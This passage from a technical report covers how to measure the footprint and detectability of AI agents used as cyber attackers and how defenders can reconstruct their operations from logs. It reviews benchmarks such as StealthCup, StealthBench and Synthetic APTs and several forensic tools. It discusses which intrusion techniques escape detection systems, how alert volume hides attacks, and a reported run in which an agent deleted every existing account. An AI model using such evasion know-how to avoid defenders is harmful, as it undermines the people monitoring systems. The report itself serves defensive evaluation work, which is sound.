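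Dividing alerts by the number of compromised machines separates Lore, at about 188, from Caldera, at about 2,150, but the figure is undefined for the other two tools, which compromised none. Caldera's figure also averages very different results, because it compromised machines only when it started with administrator rights on the Windows workstations. If each starting position had the same number of tests, about 16 machines per test from that position and none from the others would produce the published mean of 4 and standard deviation of 7. Caldera also triggered far more alerts from that position and far fewer from the two Linux ones, so its mean of 8,604 alerts doesn't describe any of the positions well.

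Dividing alerts by actions is no better. Infection Monkey carried out about 550 actions when it started on Windows and about 130,000 when it started on Linux, where a setting for container software led it to test 65,534 possible addresses. Yet the standard deviation of its alert count was only 484, so if half of its tests started on Linux, the average counts for the two systems differed by at most about 970. It therefore triggered roughly 16 alerts per action on Windows and less than 0.1 on Linux.

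The totals may be similar because many of the alerts had nothing to do with the tools. Holm and Helgeson don't report how many alerts occurred in a six-hour period without an attacker. The attacker-free periods in *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, recorded in the same cyber range, produced false matches even without simulated users. Background alerts can't fully explain the totals, because Caldera's Linux tests had significantly fewer alerts than the other tools' tests. If the background was about the same in every test, it was no larger than the totals in the Caldera Linux tests. Holm and Helgeson's study is good evidence that alert totals can fail to distinguish success from failure, but it doesn't establish that the four tools' own footprints were similar in size.

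Holm and Helgeson acknowledge that the network resembled others Lore had encountered, which biased the results in Lore's favour. They also ran Caldera with a standard set of actions, although its users normally customise it. Both points weaken the ranking of the tools, but they matter less for the alerts, since Lore did take over 53 machines, whatever the reason.

The numbers can't be carried over to AI agents. Some of the difference between an emulator's footprint and another attacker's comes from how the emulator delivers commands. *AttackMate* (2026), a paper on a tool for scripted attacks, notes that most emulators run each command in a separate process or SSH session by default, while people tend to stay in one session. In Holm and Helgeson's Linux tests, Caldera started about 200 copies of its control program on one machine and ran the same commands through each. Before comparing an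 AI agent with an emulator, the tester should check how many of the emulator's process starts and sign-ins come from how it delivers commands.

### What a footprint report should state

Holm and Helgeson published every action the tools took and the data behind each measure, so another team can recompute their averages. But without an alert count from tests with no attacker, nobody can work out how many alerts the tools added.

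Alert counts also need to be reported with the name and configuration of the detection system, because the same activity can trigger no alerts in one system and several in another. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which AI agents looked for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials.

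A report that another team can check should state at least the following:

- **Network:** the machines, software, simulated users and logging settings, including any filters or sampling.
- **Attacker:** the model and its version, the program that runs its commands, the instructions, the starting access and the budget. The instructions should make clear whether the agent had a reason to avoid notice.
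- **Defences:** each detection system, its rules and the lowest severity that counts as an alert, and whether anything could block the attacker.
- **Baseline:** the number and length of runs without an attacker, with their event and alert counts.
- **Attribution:** how the tester assigned events to the agent, and how many remain unassigned.
- **Runs:** how many started, how many the tester excluded and why, how many reached each milestone, and how many stopped at the budget.
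- **Counts for every run:** each kind of event separately, along with the actions, hours, hosts reached and steps completed, and a definition of each.
- **Summary figures:** medians with confidence intervals, the method for averaging ratios, and the weights behind any combined score.
- **Data:** the raw logs, the agent transcripts and the code that produced the counts, or the reason for withholding them.

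If the tester can't release the logs, the counts for every run are the most useful substitute. Another team can use them to calculate any of the ratios above, apply its own weights and see whether one extreme run accounts for the result, none of which it could do with only an average.

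## Testing which measures predict detection

Testers can compare two agents' footprints using counts from every run, but they can't tell from the counts alone which agent defenders would notice. They need separate evidence of what detection systems and people noticed in the same runs. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts what they notice in new cases. No published test of AI attackers appears to have checked the footprint measures this way, though several supply part of the evidence.

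### Why volume can predict poorly

Suppose defenders have a probability pᵢ of noticing event i, and noticing one event makes no difference to whether they notice another. They miss the intrusion only if they miss every event, so the probability of detection is

1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all the events.

| Intruder | Events | Chance of notice per event | Chance of detection |
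|---|---|---|---|
| Many faint events | 10,000 | 0.00001 | about 10% |
| Few conspicuous events | 20 | 0.05 | about 64% |

The smaller footprint is more than six times as likely to lead to detection. The intruder with faint events would have to leave about 103,000 to reach a 64 percent chance of detection. When the probability of detecting each event is this small, the sum of the probabilities matters more than the number of events, and that sum is 1 for the smaller footprint and 0.1 for the larger. The number of events is therefore a fair guide only among runs with a similar mix of events, where twice as many events means about twice the sum.

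Measuring each probability and applying the formula rarely works. If 10,000 events of one kind raise no alert in a test, the true probability could still be as high as 0.0003 per event, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the next 10,000 events would have a 95 percent chance of raising at least one alert. The test can't distinguish almost no chance of detection from near certainty, so testers need to observe whether whole runs are detected.

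Real events also aren't independent. Suppose the 20 conspicuous events each have a 5 percent chance of being detected because one organisation in 20 has a rule that always catches them and the others have none. The chance of detection at a randomly chosen organisation is then 5 percent, not 64, because repeating an event doesn't make detection more likely where no rule covers it.

Dependence can also raise the chance of detection, because analysts and software link weak signals. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. Each alone might not justify an investigation, but all three on one machine within a day could mean malware and stolen data. Roelofs (2024) reports a model that combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees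 and found all 592 attacks with two false alarms. That total presumably excludes attacks that raised no alerts.

Large numbers of alerts can also hide the important ones. In DEDALE, a public data set from a simulated company network, only 2 of the 130,430 Suricata alerts came from the attack, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. An analyst who read 500 alerts at random would have a 0.8 percent chance of seeing at least one of those two.

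Real attacks can be almost as rare in practice. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a working security operations centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, and about 0.01 percent of those alerts were linked to true attacks, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). At that rate, if a filter kept 99 percent of the true alerts and only 1 percent of the false ones, 99 out of 100 alerts it kept would still be false.

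An analyst's chance of noticing an event depends partly on the other alerts that analyst has seen. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which Dutt and colleagues trained two groups of participants on simulated alarms. Real attacks made up 52 percent of the alarms for one group and 12 percent for the other. Both groups then judged a set of alarms of which 32 percent were real. The group that had trained with more attacks found more of the attacks in this second set and raised fewer false alarms.

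### Designing a validation study

A validation study needs many runs with different agents, tasks and networks, including some with no intruder. Several independent detection systems should process the same logs. Two products that load the public Sigma rules will tend to miss the same attacks, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

Human analysts should review the alerts and logs without knowing which periods contain an attack. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method in which testers inject synthetic attacks into an operations centre's monitoring and score the analysts' reports. To check that the method could detect a small change, the paper compares two configurations that differ only in the number of irrelevant alerts. Its hypothesis, stated in advance, was that fewer irrelevant alerts would help analysts identify attacks but not investigate them. *Cry Wolf* (2020) provides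 an open platform for similar experiments, with real alarms from a university, both true and false.

Testing with only a few analysts saves money but gives an imprecise estimate of how detectable an intrusion is. If three out of five analysts notice an intrusion, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detectability runs from 15 to 95 percent. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with five people who had experience of log analysis, three of whom faced one attack strategy and two another.

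The tester should compute the footprint from the raw logs before seeing any verdict, and the analysts shouldn't see the footprint. Someone who already knows that analysts detected a run from its failed sign-ins may choose to count failed sign-ins. The tester should choose the measures in advance for the same reason. On average, one in 20 useless measures will pass a test at the 5 percent level by chance.

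The defenders should work from recordings, or at least not interfere with the runs. If they stop an agent early, it leaves fewer events, while an agent they don't notice can keep working and leave more. A large footprint in the event totals can then look like a sign of stealth.

The tester then fits a model to part of the data and tests it on networks and detectors left out of the fitting. Splitting the runs at random isn't enough, because the same networks and rules would appear on both sides of the split.

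*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tests detectors for attacks on the stored state of AI agents and follows several good practices. Its researchers chose all thresholds without using the held-out runs of ordinary work. If an analysis failed, they recorded insufficient data instead of "no attack". They also ran separate controls in which ordinary work changed the same stored state, because otherwise a detector that flags every change would look good. A footprint study needs such controls too, such as activity from a legitimate administrator who installs services and signs in to many machines.

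### Rank correlation, discrimination and calibration

The invented runs below lasted four hours each, and the defenders reviewed recordings of them.

| Run | Total events | New account-host pairs | Time until notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52,000 | 1 | not noticed |
| B | 18,000 | 6 | 90 minutes |
| C | 9,000 | 4 | not noticed |
| D | 6,400 | 9 | 25 minutes |
| E | 2,100 | 3 | 200 minutes |
| F | 800 | 2 | not noticed |

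**Rank correlation** measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the runs. It is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when there is no relation, and −1 when the order is reversed. It uses only the order, so run A's 52,000 events can't dominate the result. Ranking the runs by how soon defenders noticed them, with the three unnoticed runs tied for last, gives a correlation of −0.03 for total events and 0.82 for new account-host pairs.

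**Discrimination** is a measure's ability to separate runs that defenders noticed from runs they missed. It is usually quantified by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of noticed runs above a threshold against the share of missed runs above it, as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen noticed run has a higher value than a randomly chosen missed run, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every noticed run has a higher value than every missed run, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means every noticed run has a lower value. The example has nine pairs of a noticed and a missed run. The noticed run has more events in four of them, for an AUC of 0.44, and more new account-host pairs in eight, for an AUC of 0.89.

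**Calibration** is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model gives each of 50 runs a 70 percent chance of being noticed and defenders notice only 20 of them, or 40 percent, the model is badly calibrated. Such a model can still have an AUC of 1. For example, if it gives every noticed run a 90 percent chance and every missed run an 80 percent chance, it ranks every noticed run above every missed one. Since detectability is a probability, a tester who wants to state it as a number needs calibration as well as discrimination. Calibration is also likely to suffer more than discrimination when the model is used at another organisation, because a better-staffed team may notice every kind of intrusion more often without changing how the kinds rank.

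Six runs are far too few for a real study. If the true AUC is 0.7, a study with ten noticed and ten missed runs would produce a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.93, which includes 0.5, the AUC expected by chance. With 50 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.60 to 0.80.

### StealthCup: human attackers and real detectors

The StealthCup contest comes closest to the detection half of such a study. Its 52 human participants, in 12 teams, attacked copies of a realistic company network, and the organisers ranked them by the weighted alert penalty described in the previous section. Detection systems could report an attack but not block it, and teams could reset the network and try again.

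Eight teams completed the corporate objective, which was to create a new domain administrator account. Only one of them also completed the industrial objective. That team ranked last for stealth in the corporate part, which Kern and colleagues attribute to its concentration on finishing the attack.

The contest's main result was that 11 of 32 attack techniques raised no alert in any of seven set-ups. The organisers also examined false alarms in three teams' runs by rating every alert by hand on a five-point scale, from certainly harmless to certainly an attack. The table shows the share of alerts they rated certainly or probably harmless.

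| Detection system and rules | Team 2 | Team 6 | Team 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wazuh, default | 94.8% | 95.3% | 67.9% |
| Wazuh, with rules for this network | 93.2% | 92.8% | 68.0% |
| Suricata, public rules | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Suricata, with rules for this network | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Commercial endpoint product, two set-ups | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Commercial network product, default | 26.7% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

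Tuning barely changed Wazuh's share of false alarms, probably because Wazuh reports ordinary events such as successful sign-ins as low-severity alerts. The paper's abstract reports false-alarm rates above 90 percent for both open-source systems, but the detailed figures show such rates only for Wazuh, and only in two of the three teams' runs. Kern and colleagues also found that the commercial products raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, so a low false-alarm rate does not indicate that a detector would notice a given footprint.

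An action's chance of raising an alert can depend on the tool used to run it. In one case, the endpoint product raised an alert for a Windows command that a contestant ran through one tool, but not for the same command run through another.

StealthCup's scores come directly from detection systems. The organisers also compared the contestants' written accounts with host logs and network traffic. They didn't ask analysts if they would have acted on the alerts, so the penalty measures alerts, not whether a person would have noticed the intruder.

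The organisers published the host logs, packet captures, alerts, written accounts and the code that builds the network. Other researchers can count each run's processes, sign-ins and connections and test which counts correlate with alerts. They can also fit a model on one detector's alerts and test it on another's, run newer detectors over the captured traffic, or show the recordings to analysts.

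However, twelve teams on copies of one network are a small sample, and the written accounts cover only the final runs. The scoring also gave contestants a reason to avoid triggering alerts, although at least one team put finishing the attack first. If most teams avoided noisy actions, the logs contain few noisy runs, and a measure could look useless here even if it would separate noisy from quiet intrusions elsewhere. AI agents with no reason to limit their traces would probably vary more in how much noise they make.

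Other public data could fill some of the gaps. *CAM-LDS*, by Landauer and colleagues, provides logs and alerts for each scripted attack step, but the network was otherwise idle, so the data can't show how ordinary activity hides an attack. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (2024) includes simulated users and alerts from three detection systems. Its eight attack runs all follow one plan, though, so a model could do well by learning that plan.

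### StealthBench: models judging transcripts

*StealthBench* scores each run using three language models, which read the agent's full transcript and a scoring guide for the task. Each model gives a verdict on whether the agent committed a stealth failure, and a score from 0 to 1. The majority verdict determines whether the run passes, and the run's stealth score is the average of the three scores. An unreadable answer counts as a failure with a score of 0, which happened in 13 of 2,310 verdicts.

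The agents' prompt didn't mention stealth. They completed the task in 527 of 771 runs, and the judges considered 338 of those successful runs stealthy, or 43.8 percent of all runs.

The judges agreed closely. All three gave the same verdict in 87.9 percent of runs, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.834 out of a possible 1. This doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because the judges may share blind spots. All three models also took part as agents, although they weren't told whose transcript they were reading. The paper treats the agreement as evidence of consistency and leaves comparison with human experts for later.

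Nobody checked these scores against telemetry. The judges could read the agent's reasoning, which a defender could not, but they saw no logs or alerts from a detection system. Their criteria include setting off alerts, leaving identifying marks in the target's records and taking unnecessary actions, which affect whether a defender would notice, but also destroying data and mishandling passwords, which are failures even if nobody notices.

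On one task, Trinity Large Thinking took 32 steps, created one test account and scored 1. GPT-5.6 Sol took 16 steps on the same task, changed and then deleted all five existing accounts, and scored 0. The run with twice as many steps got the better score, so the score can't stand in for the size of the footprint. The 0 is still reasonable as a judgement of harm, and someone might well notice the missing accounts. Since the tasks and transcripts are public, another team could repeat the runs with logging and detectors in place and calculate the AUC of the judges' scores for predicting alerts.

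### Imitated threat groups against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs*, published in June 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and had it imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea in each run. The defender, either Opus 4.6 or the roughly 30-billion-parameter model alias2-mini, had Wazuh and other monitoring tools. The five groups, two defenders and two networks gave 20 combinations, each run for about six hours.

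The study scored stealth as the time to the first detection. Its method section defines detection broadly enough that a log entry would count, but its results describe the times as measured to the first alert or response. The narrower definition fits the long times better.

| Result | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a detection time | 9 | 4 |
| Shortest and longest time | 10 minutes, 2 hours 1 minute | 8 minutes, 2 hours |
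| Attacker never detected | 1 | 3 |
| No usable time | 0 | 3 |

Scanning and failed sign-ins were the most common triggers for detection, but even a very large number of password guesses didn't guarantee it. The paper's text mentions three runs in which the defender never detected the attacker, but its detailed results list four. In one of the four, alias2-mini missed an attacker that made more than 80,000 password guesses. In another run, Opus 4.6 did detect an attacker that made more than 50,000, but took about 90 minutes.

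Imitating a stealthy group didn't make the attacker hard to detect. The paper describes APT29, a group linked to Russian intelligence, as the stealthiest of the five, but it was the only group whose imitator defenders detected in all four runs. Four runs per group are too few to rank the groups.

The published results also list how many attack techniques each run used. Across the ten runs on the corporate network, the rank correlation between that number and the time to detection is about 0.23, if the undetected runs tie for last. Attackers that used more techniques thus tended to be detected slightly later, probably because those that escaped notice had more time to use further techniques. With only ten runs, the 95 percent interval extends from roughly −0.5 to 0.75, so the data don't establish a relation in either direction.

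Early detection didn't decide who won. The fastest detection, at 8 minutes, came in a run where the attacker went on to take all 12 hosts. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an earlier study on the same networks, one defender detected the attack early but lost the advantage by leaving passwords unchanged and locking itself out. A short detection time is therefore weak evidence that the defence succeeded, though it is good evidence that the attack was detectable.

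The researchers partly checked the times against records. A language model wrote a report on each run from the attacker's and defender's execution logs, and a person checked the report against the logs. The study doesn't report separate event counts from the hosts or network, so readers can't use its published results to test whether footprint size predicted detection.

### The evidence for each class of measure

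Uetz and colleagues provide the best figures on what separates attacks from ordinary activity, but their figures cover alerts rather than events. They used eight data sets from four test networks and one real company, scored each alert on five properties, and calculated how well each score separated alerts caused by attacks from harmless ones.

| Property of the alerts | Average AUC | Lowest and highest |
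|---|---|---|
| Different kinds close together, one-hour window | 0.87 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Number close together, one-minute window | 0.81 | 0.33 to 1.00 |
| Severity of the rule | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Irregular timing, one-day window | 0.57 | 0.01 to 0.95 |
| Rarity, one-day window | 0.48 | 0.02 to 0.99 |
| Weighted combination, tested on a data set left out of the fitting | 0.92 | 0.73 to 1.00 |

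When the researchers fitted and tested the combination on the same data set, the average was 0.97, so testing on new data lowered the result a little. The held-out test was still easier than a test on unrelated data, because three environments supplied two data sets each and the fitting data often included the same attack monitored by another detector. The combination scored 1.00 on both unpaired data sets, which is encouraging, although one came from an extension of another network in the study.

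**Volume.** Many alerts within a minute are a useful sign of an attack, but this doesn't show that a large total of events predicts detection. The previous section's comparison of four attack tools suggests it doesn't, since the most and least successful tools produced nearly the same number of alerts. Alert volume also depends on how people write rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network rules create significantly more work for analysts if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Two organisations could therefore get very different alert counts from the same footprint.

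**Failed sign-ins and scan breadth** have the most direct support of any event counts as predictors of detection, because they were its main triggers in *Synthetic APTs*. That evidence comes from a few runs with one attacker model and AI defenders, and the triggers were identified only after the fact. Nobody has yet used the counts to predict detection in new runs.

**Variety.** The number of different kinds of alert did better than chance in all eight data sets. Uetz and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because a fault or harmless change tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly, while an attack with several stages triggers different ones. The closest footprint measure would be the number of different kinds of event the agent causes on one host within an hour. Nobody appears to have tested this measure, but it is a good candidate for a validation study.

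**Rarity.** Rarity's AUC averaged 0.48 but varied widely. For one simulated attack, it was 0.99 on Suricata alerts and 0.07 on Wazuh alerts. Attack alerts made up less than half a percent of the Suricata alerts but a third of the Wazuh alerts, so they probably weren't rare in Wazuh. The rarity weights in this report's host measures avoid this problem because they use frequencies from runs with no intruder. The poor average is therefore weak evidence against those weights, but there is no direct evidence for them either.

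A rule's severity level helps predict detection in some systems, but its predictions were at or close to chance in three of the eight data sets. The level also depends on the rule writer's judgement, so a tester can't calculate it from the footprint alone.

Counts of services, lasting changes, new account-host pairs and bytes sent could plausibly predict detection. Defenders often write rules for new services and unusual sign-ins, and a large outgoing transfer may mean stolen data. No published study appears to have tested whether these counts predict detection across AI-run intrusions.

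**Pace and thoroughness.** Irregular timing did only slightly better than chance on average, and speed, which is a different measure, remains untested as a predictor. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with three experts, who agreed that patterns in an attacker's output are the most reliable way to tell autonomous AI from misuse directed by a person. One argued that people do the minimum they need, while an AI does far more than the task requires. These are expert opinions about identifying an AI once someone is already looking at its work. A tester could find out whether thoroughness makes defenders look in the first place by comparing agents that reach the same goal with different numbers of unnecessary actions.

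## Rebuilding an agent's operation from logs

Defenders who notice an intrusion have to find out what the intruder did to know which passwords to change, which machines to rebuild and whom to inform. Reconstruction means working out the intruder's actions, their order and their effects from the surviving records. In a test, we can measure how well defenders do this by comparing their account with the agent's transcript.

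### From raw logs to a sequence of actions

*When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), a blog post on digital forensics, describes how investigators usually work. They move from an account to a machine, from the machine to its process tree, from a process to a file and from the file to a time. They also compare host, sign-in and network records, and build a timeline from them. The procedure has six steps:

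1. Preserve the logs.
2. Align the clocks.
3. Decode and group the events.
4. Link the events by process, credential and connection.
5. Propose a sequence.
6. Mark each link as observed or inferred.

Responders should copy each log before its oldest entries expire, calculate a checksum for each copy and note the period it covers. A log that begins two days after the break-in can't show that nothing happened earlier. Responders may also have to balance preserving evidence against containing the intrusion quickly. In December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure and urged faster containment, according to Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026). Containment can destroy evidence, since restarting a machine clears its memory and reinstalling it erases its disk. Disconnecting the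 machine from the network but leaving it switched on often stops the intruder and preserves both the memory and the disk.

The next step is to account for differences between the machines' clocks. For example, an intruder who controls a web server might move from it to a database server whose clock is 90 seconds slow.

| Recorded time | Corrected time | Machine | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | 10:02:10 | Web server | The web program starts a shell |
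| 10:02:14 | 10:02:14 | Web server | The shell starts an SSH client |
| 10:02:15 | 10:02:15 | Web server | The SSH client connects to the database server from port 51840 |
| 10:00:46 | 10:02:16 | Database server | The account "backup" signs in from the web server, port 51840 |
| 10:00:49 | 10:02:19 | Database server | The new session starts a database export |

Without the clock correction, the sign-in appears 89 seconds before the connection that carried it. Responders can estimate a clock error from ordinary connections that both machines recorded. They shouldn't estimate it from the suspicious connection alone, because the correction would then create the close match in time, and the match would no longer be evidence that the two records belong together.

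Decoding turns the logs into readable text. Linux audit logs, for example, write some command arguments in hexadecimal, and scripts may arrive compressed or encoded. Responders should keep the original next to the decoded version so others can check the decoding. Grouping then combines entries that describe the same action, such as the 96 entries from the single WinRS command. Responders may also have to split an AI agent's entries, since an agent can send several checks as one command.

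Responders next link the events in a provenance graph, where the nodes are processes, files, accounts and connections, and the arrows run from cause to effect. A link is observed if a record shows it directly, or if two records share an identifier that belongs to only one process, session or connection. Any other link is inferred.

| Cause | Effect | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web program | Shell | Parent process identifier | Observed |
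| Shell | SSH client | Parent process identifier | Observed |
| SSH client | Sign-in as "backup" | Same address and port in both logs, one second apart | Observed |
| Sign-in as "backup" | Database export | Session identifier | Observed |
| Password in a settings file on the web server | Sign-in as "backup" | The file contains the password, but no log covers reading it | Inferred |

If the intruder took the password from the settings file, as the inferred link suggests, responders can close that route by changing the password and removing it from the file. If the password came from somewhere else, that source is still exposed. Because the link is marked as inferred, responders know to look for other sources, and they can drop the link later without questioning the rest of the graph.

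The graph also limits the possible sequences, because an effect can't come before its cause. Corrected timestamps determine most of the remaining order. Some actions have no meaningful order because the agent ran them in parallel, as with the eight overlapping SSH sessions in the marimo intrusion. Responders should list these actions side by side.

Responders to a real intrusion must also separate the agent's events from ordinary use, and they don't have the attacker-free runs that a tester can record for comparison. Even a complete graph doesn't show the agent's reasons. *When the AI lies to its own logs* argues that the usual method starts to fail when a company's own AI systems do its work, because key evidence can disappear inside the model. When an outside intruder's model runs elsewhere, that evidence never reaches the victim's machines.

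### Scoring a reconstruction against the transcript

The tester first has to define a match. One workable rule is that a claimed action matches a true one if both have the same machine, the same command or effect, and times within a few seconds of each other. Each true action can match only one claim, so listing an action twice doesn't raise the score. Four measures then cover different kinds of error:

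- **Recall** is the share of true actions that the responders recovered.
- **Precision** is the share of claimed actions that are true.
- **Order accuracy** is the share of pairs of matched actions that the responders put in the right order, leaving out pairs that ran in parallel.
- **Causal accuracy** applies recall and precision to the links between actions.

Suppose an agent took 1,000 actions. The responders list 700, and 630 of them match the transcript.

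recall = 630 / 1,000 = 63%

precision = 630 / 700 = 90%

The responders missed 370 of the agent's actions and listed 70 that it never took. An administrator whose account the agent also used may have taken some of those 70. Precision and recall should be reported together, because responders can raise precision by listing only the actions they are sure of, or recall by listing everything suspicious.

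Order accuracy can make a reconstruction look better than it is. The 630 matched actions form 198,135 pairs, and a random order would get about half of them right. If a wrong clock moves 30 consecutive actions from the end of the list to the beginning, 18,000 pairs are wrong, but order accuracy is still 91 percent. The tester should also report the largest block of misplaced actions.

For the links, suppose the true graph has 600 and the responders draw 550, of which 440 are correct. Recall is 73 percent and precision 80 percent. Scoring observed and inferred links separately is more informative:

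| Links the responders drew | Number | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 400 | 390 | 98% |
| Inferred | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| All | 550 | 440 | 80% |

In this example, the overall figure of 80 percent is not accurate for either the observed links or the inferred ones. The observed links are reliable enough to act on, but the inferred ones are only leads to check.

Recall can be low because the logs are incomplete or because responders missed actions that were recorded. If 150 of the 1,000 actions left no record, nobody could have recovered more than 850 without guessing, and the responders' recall among recorded actions is 630 / 850, or 74 percent. Such gaps in logs are common. In the scripted attacks of Landauer and colleagues, 45 of 243 steps left no events, so at most 81 percent of the steps could be recovered from those logs without guessing. The tester should publish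 recall for all actions and for recorded actions, to show how much of the shortfall comes from logging and how much from analysis.

Matching thousands of actions by hand is slow. For an operation of 8,000 commands, like the largest in Unit 42's account, a random sample of 200 of the agent's actual actions would estimate recall to within about 7 percentage points. Estimating precision requires a separate sample from the responders' list.

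### One exposed credential against 300 failed probes

Recall treats all actions alike, but their consequences differ greatly. The 1,000 actions in the example might divide like this:

| Kind of action | True | Recovered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed probes | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Successful searches and lookups | 350 | 286 | 82% |
| Copying data | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Sign-ins to further machines | 15 | 14 | 93% |
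| Changes that survive a reboot | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Exposing a credential | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 630 | 63% |

The fifth exposed credential matters far more to the victim than the other 300 failed probes, but finding it would raise recall only from 63 to 63.1 percent, while finding the probes would raise it to 93 percent. Responders who don't know that the intruder read a cloud key won't replace it, and the intruder can use it to return after they have cleaned every machine. If the intruder has already used the key, the actions taken with it will also appear in the graph without a cause, or with a wrong one.

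Responders can learn from failed probes what the intruder was looking for and which other machines need checking. But they usually learn little more from 300 probes of the same service than from the first ten, and missing a failed probe doesn't leave the intruder with access.

A tester should therefore report recall for each kind of action and list every missed action that exposed a credential, gave access, copied data or made a lasting change. The example has six such actions, few enough for a reader to judge each one. A single score weighted by importance would again depend on the choice of weights.

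### Benchmarks of AI investigators

CFA-bench, an early benchmark, tests AI agents on network forensics. One task is to identify which software flaw the attacker exploited and give its CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw. Fumero and colleagues extended the benchmark for their own system, CyberSleuth. They found that CyberSleuth identified the right flaw in 68 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for CFA-bench's best agent. On ten further attacks that used flaws from 2025, CyberSleuth was right in 80 percent, though with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 percent.

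These scores measure whether the investigator found how the intruder got in, but not recall, the share of the operation that the investigator rebuilt. A panel of 25 experts judged CyberSleuth's reports complete, useful and coherent, but expert ratings can't replace recall because a report can seem complete while omitting an action the reader has no reason to expect.

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing full reconstruction. Its benchmark has 450 cases: 318 single attack steps and 132 multi-stage attacks. The investigator receives the defenders' logs with no hint about the attack and has to produce a provenance graph with the steps, their causes and the evidence for each. The ten hardest cases average 83 log files. The paper also reports an average of 531,000 characters of logs per case, but its averages for the easy, medium and hard groups are all higher,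 so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested 11 agent systems, each with three language models. Another model, GLM-5.2, compared each graph with a reference graph and gave five scores from 0 to 1. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its own systems.

| What the judge compared | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Individual attack steps | 0.38 | 0.89 |
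| Steps of a longer attack, ignoring order | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Order and causes | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Entities, links and their details | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Overall account of the attack | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The scores are a model's ratings, so 0.65 doesn't mean that 65 percent of the links were right, but the gap between the second and third rows is still informative. DyLAN, which scored best at finding steps, fell from 0.77 to 0.62 when the judge also considered order and causes. Because one score covers both, readers can't tell whether wrong times or wrong causes lowered the score more.

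An account can include the right programs and still misstate what happened. In one case, a Python process started a shell, which then started two programs, one that adjusts terminal settings and one that made a script executable. An agent system called AgentVerse incorrectly reported that Python started the terminal program directly, and that the terminal program caused both the other program to run and the script to change. The audit log recorded the shell as the parent, so AgentVerse had misread the evidence.

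Chen and colleagues' own system, CyberProvenance, had the highest scores on four of the five measures. It reruns the steps it proposes in an isolated network and revises those that fail. This catches impossible steps, but a successful rerun shows only that a step was possible, not that the intruder took it. Even this system averaged 0.84 to 0.87 on single-step attacks and 0.69 to 0.73 on longer ones.

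The benchmark probably makes reconstruction look easier than it is in practice, for two reasons. First, experts removed cases with incomplete traces or too little evidence, which real responders often face. Second, Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, produced the reference graphs from the attackers' logs. Another model and then human experts checked the graphs, but an investigator built on a similar model might describe attacks in some of the same ways.

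*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether AI agents can reconstruct attack chains from evidence. Chen and colleagues list it with 69 cases and note that it provides logs and requires full attack chains, unlike the seven other earlier benchmarks they compare. They don't compare scores, and doing so would mean little unless both benchmarks defined a correct link the same way.

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to reconstruct attacks when evidence is missing. The system's precision averaged 91.3 percent across four data sets with logs intact, and fell but stayed above 84 percent after targeted deletion of 70 percent of the logs. Recall also fell, but the abstract doesn't give the amount. In 95.7 percent of investigations, the system stopped and reported insufficient evidence instead of inventing links. Stopping is right when evidence is missing,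 but it means the high precision may apply to only a small recovered part of the attack. The result assumes that at least one independent source of records survived, and it applies to deleted records, not altered ones.

| Test | Cases | Where the attacks came from |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSleuth, extending CFA-bench | 30 | Researchers ran known exploits against web services |
| CyberClear | 450 | Public data sets, including the scripted steps of Landauer and colleagues |
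| DiagChain | 69 | Listed as "real-world" |
| HunterAgent | 3 public data sets and 40 further traces | The public sets contain human exercises from 2018 and 2019 and attacks that researchers simulated |

The "real-world" label doesn't show who or what carried out DiagChain's attacks, since Chen and colleagues also apply it to their own benchmark, which includes some scripted attacks. None of the four is known to use logs from an AI attacker, so the scores may be too high or too low for AI-run intrusions. An agent's thousands of commands and repeated failures give an investigator more to sort through, but its section headers and explanatory comments may make the purpose of each step easier to recognise. A tester with transcripts and logs from an AI agent's runs could check this by giving the logs to the same investigators.

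### Identifying the attacker's model and software

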